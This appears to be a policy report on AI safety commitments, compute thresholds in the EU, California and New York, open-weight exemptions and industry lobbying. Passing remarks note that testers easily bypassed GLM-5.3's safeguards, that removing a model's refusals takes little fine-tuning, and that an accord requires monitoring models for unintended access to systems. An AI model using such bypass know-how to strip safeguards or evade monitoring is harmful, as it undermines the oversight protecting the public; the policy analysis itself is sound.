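Of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, nine had already signed the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues list the other seven as xAI, Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu. Six companies that had signed the White House commitments, including Nvidia, did not initially sign the Seoul ones.

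The Seoul text also asked companies to publish a safety framework, and outsiders can check whether they did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories, including seven of the nine American companies but only Cohere, G42 and Naver of the seven from elsewhere. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were not listed, though some may have published a framework since. Ten out of sixteen is a respectable result for a pledge with no penalty, but publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the pledge to keep, because each company decides what its framework should contain.

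Zhipu is the most important of the missing six because it later released GLM-5.3. Under the Seoul commitments, a company sets its own limit for intolerable risk and withholds any model whose risk it cannot keep within that limit. Zhipu withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which seems consistent with its pledge, and then published them with safeguards that Anthropic's testers easily bypassed. Because Zhipu has not published a limit, outsiders cannot tell whether it broke its commitment.

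In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the government. They included Zhipu, which had also signed at Seoul, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which had not. The companies promised, much as Western developers have, to red-team models before release and to have teams responsible for safety. A developer that has already promised to test its models has less to concede in any future negotiation over a wider pledge. But the commitments are weak evidence of how the companies behave, because no foreign government is a party and outsiders see few of the results.

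The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade developers on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI a D, and Alibaba a D−. Zhipu, Meta and xAI had signed at Seoul, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had not. Among the companies graded D or D−, neither signing at Seoul nor nationality was a good predictor of the grade. The experts give weight to what companies disclose, so the grades probably understate the safety practices of developers that publish little in English.

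Governments' declarations at the same summits became vaguer as more countries took part. Just under thirty governments signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which dealt largely with safety. The 2025 Paris declaration had 64 signatories, not including the United States or Britain. Özcan and colleagues point out that it endorsed open-source AI for the public without addressing the particular problems of advanced models. The 2026 New Delhi declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, considers in line with the Trump administration's positions. The change of government in Washington explains that wording at least as well as the increase in participating countries does.

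### Signing and refusing the European code

A company that refuses a White House pledge has no further obligation, but one that refuses the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does. The European Commission offered signatories "streamlined compliance" in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that did not sign could expect stricter checks, according to the French law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025).

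The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha among them. Anthropic also signed. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta had announced on 18 July that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules. Companies can sign the chapters separately because the transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of general-purpose models, while the safety chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. This option committed xAI to the part of the code that matters most for dangerous capabilities. It also let xAI decline promises that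 its competitors had accepted, which the next company to negotiate can cite as a precedent.

A year after its refusal, Meta signed a different European code, on labelling AI-generated content, so it does not seem to object to European codes in general. According to Zhang Ying (2026), writing in Internet Law Review, about 190 organisations had signed this second code by August 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The Chinese model developers again did not sign. The only Chinese-owned signatory Zhang names is the computer maker Lenovo.

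Zhang thinks Chinese developers face risks whether or not they sign. Signing could help them sell in Europe but might lead Beijing to restrict the export of their most advanced weights. Not signing means higher compliance costs and no part in writing the rules. So far, though, they have kept their European customers without signing. Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba and is building Qwen into its product-design software, and other European companies are moving some of their work to Chinese models. Zhang adds that Washington's brief restrictions on Anthropic's models in June made European buyers warier of depending on American suppliers. Developers have little reason to sign as long as European companies can use their models anyway.

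### The accord of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By December, the White House was listing SpaceX in place of xAI. The companies accepted four measures, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. On 3 December, officials and the companies met and set dates for the measures, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

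| Measure | What each company accepted | Dates set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and in use, especially for hacking, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from getting into technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
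| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the same controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord more precise than the 2023 commitments, which had no such dates. They also mean each company should hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check.

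The accord carries no penalties and no duty to publish audit results, as PYMNTS, a financial news site, points out. Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as "a start". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law as the technology develops.

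Wang and colleagues had recommended making the 2023 commitments precise, suited to the companies that make them and open to public verification. The accord does somewhat better on the first two, since it has dates and all its signatories except perhaps Nvidia are best known for their own advanced models or services. It does worse on the third. In 2023 companies promised to report publicly on their models' abilities, limitations and safety tests, and to work towards sharing information with governments. Neither promise is among the accord's four measures. An outside auditor may well find more than a public report would contain, but the public may never see those findings.

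The membership is also much smaller. Only five of the sixteen companies that made the earlier commitments signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which scored 73% and 67% in the compliance study, did not sign. Neither did any foreign developers, such as Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Most of the companies known mainly for open-weight models are therefore absent. Some signatories publish weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but they cannot monitor a downloaded model in use, which the first measure would require.

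The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), notes a gap between the accord's language and its membership. The accord refers to every company "training and deploying frontier models". Few companies train such models, but many deploy them, and it is unclear whether any of the deployers will adopt the accord.

Smaller developers had already complained about being left out. In August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to clarify how it would oversee frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy that the resulting rules were not public. There may be security reasons for secrecy, but a company cannot follow rules it is not allowed to read, so secrecy keeps out even newcomers willing to comply. Some critics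 also see the accord as protection for incumbents.

Adding members may also create legal trouble. Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' regular meetings to set standards could raise antitrust concerns. As more competitors attend, a safety agreement could look more like an agreement to restrict competition. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between the companies to slow AI development.

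The accord will probably survive without open-weight and foreign developers because it places little burden on its members. None of the four measures requires a company to delay a launch, so a signatory loses few sales to rivals that have not signed. If the six later agreed to hold models back until the auditors had finished, the absence of those developers would threaten the accord much more.

### A floor under the industry, or cover for the laggards

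The optimistic view of a broad, weak pledge is that it sets a minimum standard. A company that signs has to assign somebody to the problem, its employees and customers can quote the promise back at it, and a legislature can later turn the text into law, roughly as California did with safety frameworks. The pessimistic view is that a company with poor practices signs to share the reputation of companies with good ones, then changes nothing.

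The best-known evidence for the pessimistic view comes from the chemical industry. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, the industry's American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, even when a powerful trade association backs it.

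The White House commitments had the same weakness. Scored on their practices at the end of 2024, the original seven companies averaged 69%. Adding the September group lowers the average to 56%, and adding Apple lowers it to 53%. A customer or official who knew only that a company had signed would have had less reason to be impressed as the group grew. Enlargement also reduces what careful companies gain from signing, unless the government distinguishes between members.

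However, this falls short of what King and Lenox showed. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once and scored none outside the pledge, so we cannot tell from their study whether signing changed any company's behaviour. Apple might have scored even lower if it hadn't signed. The pledge could also have set a floor for some promises but not others. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had reason to do anyway because it is good advertising, but only two shared private information with the government.

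Applying the chemical industry test to AI would mean tracking signatories and non-signatories over several years, using a measure that the companies do not control. King and Lenox had such a measure because American law required factories to report their toxic releases to a public inventory. Researchers who study AI pledges still depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. The accord's auditors could supply some of the missing evidence, but the six companies have not promised to release it, and there will be no comparable evidence about developers that did not join.

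## Thresholds and exemptions that new developers fall outside

A law can bind a developer that has refused to sign anything, but only if the developer or its model falls within the law's scope. The European Union, California and New York all define that scope partly by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. If a new developer builds a comparable model with less computation, it can stay below the threshold without any change to the law, which is a case of drift.

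Compute thresholds have practical advantages. Developers plan their computing before a training run, so they can tell in advance whether a rule will apply, and no official has to test the model. A high threshold also spares smaller companies from the rule. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the EU set its threshold to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then making.

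### What the laws cover

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, text current to 27 July 2026). The Act then treats it as a model with systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can contest the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the computation suggests, but not by citing its safeguards. The rules also cover companies outside the EU that offer models in the EU, including as downloads.

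California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same number and also counts later training, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

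Both states then sort developers by revenue. California classes frontier developers as large if their annual gross revenues are above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York uses the same threshold and counts the revenue of affiliated companies towards it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California also counts affiliates' revenue. Illinois' SB 315 also combines compute and revenue tests.

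| Law | Model threshold | Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | From some paperwork, and only below the systemic-risk level |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year, with affiliates | Not part of the two tests |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year, with affiliates | Not part of the two tests |

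### What open-source developers do not have to do

The AI Act's open-source exemption is narrow. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists two duties the exemption removes: keeping technical documentation for regulators and giving information to companies that build on the model. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a qualifying developer from outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the same duties as a closed one.

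To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require additional permission from companies with many users, though they allow proportionate safety restrictions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so it would not qualify. The recent Chinese licences that require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms probably wouldn't either.

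What matters much more to an open-weight developer is staying below 10²⁵ FLOP, because the duty to test for dangerous capabilities starts there.

### Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3

For many language models, a simple approximation gives the training computation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts the weights.

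Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Training its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, calculated as 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³). That is well above the EU threshold but only 38% of the threshold in California and New York.

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The approximation should therefore count only these active parameters. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

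The Commission also lets developers estimate computation by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to about 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in an example using similar chips. The two estimates differ by half, but both are below the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3 approached the performance of GPT-4-class models on several benchmarks, so some strong models already fell below the threshold within months of the Act entering into force.

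Newer open-weight models are larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but parameter count alone does not determine which thresholds it crosses. Under the illustrative assumptions that it activates the same share of its parameters as DeepSeek-V3 and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training would have taken about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would then be subject to the EU's systemic-risk rules but fall outside both American laws.

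The EU threshold may soon cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Many of them will be nowhere near the frontier, while an unusually efficient model could be capable and still exempt.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many new developers start from an open-weight model instead of training their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for the new version if its extra training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

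A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. The Commission accepts that few modifications are likely to reach this level at present. Even a company that does reach it has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the full safety duties apply to the modified model.

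The rule makes sense for ordinary fine-tuning, since a hospital that adapts a model to its own records should not have to repeat the developer's work. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous. Removing a model's refusals, for example, takes far less than a third of the original computation. The original developer can foresee that somebody will do this, so its risk assessment before release should cover it. That works only if the original model is above the threshold and its developer obeys the law.

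When a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission counts the computation used to produce them toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A developer who continued training DeepSeek-V3 would reach the threshold after adding about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the amount used to train the original model.

According to IRMI, a frontier developer in New York must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. A company that downloads a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lightly fine-tunes it would not qualify.

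### Why training compute says less about capability than it did

When legislators chose these thresholds, the most reliable way to make a model more capable was to train a bigger one on more data, but developers now have several other ways.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the larger model. It does count the computation used to generate the training examples, including discarded ones, unless those examples are publicly accessible. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and then generates 2 trillion tokens of private training data. Generating the data takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on that data adds 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model's official total is about 1.8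 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU threshold, although training the larger model took ten times the threshold. A developer that distills a rival's closed model can't do this calculation accurately because it doesn't know how large that model is.

According to the legal publisher JD Supra, New York's original act directly covered distilled models if the computing used to train them cost more than $5 million, and California's law had no equivalent.

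The EU and both states include reinforcement learning in their computing totals, but a total doesn't show how much ability each operation added. By Zhipu's account, GLM-5.3 had the same base model as GLM-5.2 but was much better at hacking. A regulator looking at the size of the base model would have seen no difference between them.

Users can also get more out of a finished model by giving it longer to reason or more attempts at a task, neither of which counts as training. If each attempt at an attack independently has a 4% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. The owner of a closed model can limit how much computing a suspicious customer uses, but nobody can limit how much is used to run downloaded weights.

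Computation still matters to a model's capability, and the most capable models of 2026 almost certainly used a great deal of it. But the compute threshold is now better at identifying rich developers than dangerous models.

### A revenue test and a free model

California and New York use revenue to find companies that can afford to comply. This works less well for a developer that gives its model away, since a free model may bring in no money however many people download it.

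With the Commission's example figures for chip speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 56 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek used in its own accounts, that would cost roughly $112 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. A start-up that raised this from investors would count as a frontier developer under both laws, but could avoid the duties reserved for large developers because investment is not revenue.

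New York's original test would probably have covered it. JD Supra reports that the RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. In 2026 the state replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

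The revenue test covers some open-weight developers. Alibaba and Meta earn far more than $500 million from their other businesses, so either would be a large frontier developer if it trained a model above the compute threshold. The test does not cover independent laboratories with rich backers and few sales. It is also based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 would not face the heavier duties until January 2028.

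### Who can move the thresholds

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, which fills in details of a law without a full new legislative process. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and the threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July, days before the Commission gained the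 power to fine developers.

Raising the threshold would ease the burden on companies whose models are well behind the frontier, but it would leave efficient models like DeepSeek-V3 even further below it. To cover V3, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the rules would then cover many more models than the tens now approaching 10²⁵.

California's legislators made the thresholds in SB 53 harder to change. An earlier version let the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered. According to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis, legislators removed that power to address opposition and replaced it with an annual report in which the state's technology department can only recommend changes. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold.

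The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Drift in California is therefore partly deliberate, because the legislature foresaw the gap and left it for a later law.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a case of displacement, because it repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. The change brought New York's law closer to California's and had no obvious connection with any new developer.

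### What could replace a compute threshold

Regulators could instead test what a model can do. The AI Act already allows this, because the 10²⁵ figure is only a presumption about capability, and the Commission can add benchmarks. But somebody has to run the tests, and they can't do so until a model exists, whereas a developer can estimate computation before training starts. Developers can also train a model to do well or badly on a known test. The June 2026 executive order avoids this by using classified tests of hacking ability, so a company cannot check beforehand whether its model will count.

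The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A developer whose open-weight models stay four months behind the frontier might never reach that level, even once its models can do things that alarmed governments the year before. A fixed test, such as whether a model can build a complete attack without help, would avoid this problem. It would cover more developers as the ability became common, which would be expensive but would at least keep dangerous models covered.

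The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it is below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This is the most direct way to cover a model like DeepSeek-V3. It gives developers less certainty, though they can ask for a reassessment after six months. Delay is a bigger problem, because the duties that come with designation begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision, and by then anyone may have downloaded the weights. The developer can be made to assess the next version, but designation cannot restrict copies of the current version.

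Rules could instead apply to a whole company once it spends enough on developing AI. New York's original spending test was a step in this direction. Unlike a threshold for individual models, such a rule can cover a small distilled model if its developer spends enough. It would still miss a newcomer with one efficient model, and regulators would need reliable financial accounts from private companies, some of them abroad.

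Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer may publish a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks. Less capable models could remain open while more dangerous ones stayed restricted. Whether the developer can manage the risks is the right question, and it has to be settled before the weights are published, because the answer cannot affect the release afterwards. Somebody would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and because current safeguards do not survive determined fine-tuning, a strict standard could amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. A developer in a country without the rule could publish anyway.

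I don't expect any of these to work alone. Regulators can still use a compute threshold as an easy first filter to decide where to look, and adding designation and a fixed capability test would cover some of the models it misses.

### Leaving small and open developers out on purpose

Some exemptions are deliberate. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 25% for one earning $20 million. Rules that apply equally to both could protect the larger company from competition. An earlier California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as deliberately light-touch and aimed at the largest developers, after the governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. In 2026, Washington also deliberately exempted open-weight models from testing.

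The case for exempting open developers depends less on their size. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A closed developer can satisfy rules about monitoring and access because it controls the model, but an open developer above the threshold may have no clear way to comply. Users would then depend on a few companies for capable AI. With open weights, users can inspect a model for hidden faults, adapt it to their own work and keep confidential data away from the developer. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

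The commentary also argues that governments should restrict open models only on confident evidence of harm, and that the best models at the time gave bad actors a negligible advantage. The second claim no longer holds for hacking, as GLM-5.3 shows. The point about compliance has held up better, since no law can make a developer monitor copies it does not control.

AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, a requirement for frontier developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and explain the decision to publish. An open-weight developer can do this before it releases the weights. The delay need not be long, since UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities within a week of its launch. But a week would probably be too short to test for biological risks as well.

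## How open-weight developers change political coalitions

Thresholds and exemptions result from lobbying, and a developer that publishes its weights changes who lobbies. Start-ups build products on its model, cloud companies host it and chipmakers sell the hardware that runs it. All of them lose something if a government restricts the model, although most have never made a safety promise. Their influence was visible in Brussels in 2023 and in California in 2024, and it was greatest in Washington in 2026.

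### Why a company might want a rule

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) helps explain why some companies ask for regulation. It shows that a company can profit from a measure that increases its own costs if the measure increases its competitors' costs by more. This strategy can be profitable immediately, whereas selling below cost to drive competitors out means losing money first. It can also work when competitors stay in the market, as long as they charge more or sell less.

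Suppose a leading AI company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. A testing rule costs it $1 per subscriber each month and costs its smaller rivals $4, because they spread the cost of a testing team over fewer subscribers. If the rivals' higher costs push the market price up to $23 and the leader keeps its subscribers, it earns an extra $2 on each, or $20 million a month. If the price rose by only 50 cents, the rule would reduce the leader's profit.

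An open-weight rival's model is free to download, and the companies that host it compete on price, so a compliance cost that falls on the developer barely affects what users pay. A rule hurts such a developer mainly by demanding something it cannot do however much it spends, such as switching off every copy. Such a rule is also hard to enforce abroad, so an American company could use it much more easily against Meta than against Moonshot.

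Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how groups with different motives can support the same regulation. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers profited from the same bans, which closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a reason for the bans that they could state in public. On this account, moral supporters care most that a rule exists, while commercial supporters care about its details, especially who is exempt.

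Safety advocates and large closed developers could form an alliance in support of AI regulation. In September 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both groups already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That overlap does not prove bad faith, since a good rule can also be profitable for some of its supporters. Researchers who value openness and companies that sell chips can form the same kind of alliance against regulation.

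### Mistral and the European talks of 2023

Mistral, a Paris company, was about seven months old when it became a factor in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. It had released its first model as a free download in September 2023. By then EU negotiators were in the last round of talks and moving towards binding duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying models largely alone.

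Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was making the same argument in public. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was an adviser to the company and a shareholder in it. Germany's own developer, Aleph Alpha, lobbied along similar lines. Italy had no comparable company, so protecting a national champion cannot be the whole explanation. All three governments also worried about falling further behind the United States.

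Open-source developers got only part of what they wanted from the December 2023 compromise on the EU AI Act. It kept binding duties for the most powerful models and gave open-source developers only a narrow exemption from paperwork.

In February 2024 Mistral launched its new flagship, Mistral Large, as a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which took a small stake. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because France had defended Mistral as an independent European alternative. Mistral continued to publish weights for other models, and its change of plan may have been an ordinary response to the cost of training. Still, the episode is a reason to base the exemption on how a developer releases each model, as the Act does, because Mistral could not carry the exemption over to a closed model.

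### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the weights from theft and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure. It would also have required outside audits from 2026 and let the attorney general sue.

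Open-weight developers objected most to two of these duties. The first was the duty to be able to shut a model down. Nobody can shut down a copy on a stranger's computer, so legislators limited this duty to copies under the developer's control. The second was responsibility for modified versions. Under the amended bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a version fine-tuned by somebody else unless that person had spent at least $10 million on it. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that, so a company like Meta would have had to judge, before release, what strangers might do with its model, and defend that judgment in court if harm resulted.

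This was much harder to fix by amendment, because the possibility that strangers would misuse a powerful model was one of the main reasons for the bill. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator opposed it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would harm open-source development and academic research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies.

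OpenAI and Google both opposed Wiener's bill, and OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have come under the bill, supported it. If safety rules were mainly a weapon against open-weight rivals, all the big closed developers should have supported the bill. OpenAI and Google may have expected to lose more from their own legal risk than they would gain from Meta's difficulties, which would be consistent with Salop and Scheffman. Even so, their opposition is good evidence that closed developers do not automatically favour strict rules.

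Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where people used the models. Supporters of open weights had added to the pressure for a veto, but he did not adopt their argument.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Wiener won a wider coalition for the new bill by dropping every duty that could have stopped a release. It had no shutdown duty, no compulsory audits and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. An open-weight developer can meet the bill's main duties, publication and incident reporting, without controlling anyone's copy of the model. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Meta and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, spoke favourably of SB 53 once it was law.

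### The June order and Kimi K3

The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to design its tests and the voluntary framework around them. The law firm Ropes & Gray mentions no exception for open-weight models in its section-by-section review of the order. Officials therefore had to decide who would be tested while they wrote the framework, which gave companies two months to influence the decision.

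Taking part was voluntary, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts or trusted partner status. Ropes & Gray expected a widely used voluntary scheme to become a standard of care. It also noted that foreign governments might object if their companies submitted models to an American signals intelligence agency.

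Closed developers had just learned that less formal pressure could stop them from selling their models. In June the administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI worked "very closely with the government" before it launched GPT-5.6 Sol later that month, its president, Greg Brockman, told Forlini.

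On 16 July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which came close to the American frontier at a much lower price. Within days, the press was reporting that the administration had revived a plan to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Officials also weighed sanctions against Chinese developers over distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of copying from American models and illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. David Sacks, meanwhile, was publicly championing open-weight AI.

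The threat of a ban united companies that had little else in common. Start-ups and their investors were already lobbying as "Little Tech". One of the lobby's organisations, the American Innovators Network, whose partners include Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, argues in *America's Little Tech Imperative* that complicated rules can stifle start-ups competing with larger firms. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) names Nvidia and a newly formed Little Tech Association as the leaders of the campaign that followed.

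### Who signed the July letter, and when

The campaign's main document was *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a three-page letter dated 24 July. Microsoft organised it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Signatories joined so quickly that accounts written a few days apart give different lists.

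| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator |
| 25–26 July | Google and OpenAI join over the weekend |
| By 2 August | 235 signatories, now including Amazon |
| Still absent in late November | Anthropic |

The first row comes from the original version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) gives the date Google and OpenAI joined. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* was therefore correct about the original list of signatories but out of date within two days. IT-Online includes OpenAI among the companies lobbying for restrictions but also lists it as a signatory.

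Many of the later signatories to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) build no frontier models. The expanded list includes Uber, Spotify, Comcast, Siemens and DoorDash, one of the companies that House committees later examined over its use of Chinese models. Open-weight developers bring businesses like these into the politics of AI. These businesses had nothing to do with Kimi K3's release, but they wanted to keep access to cheap models that they could run themselves.

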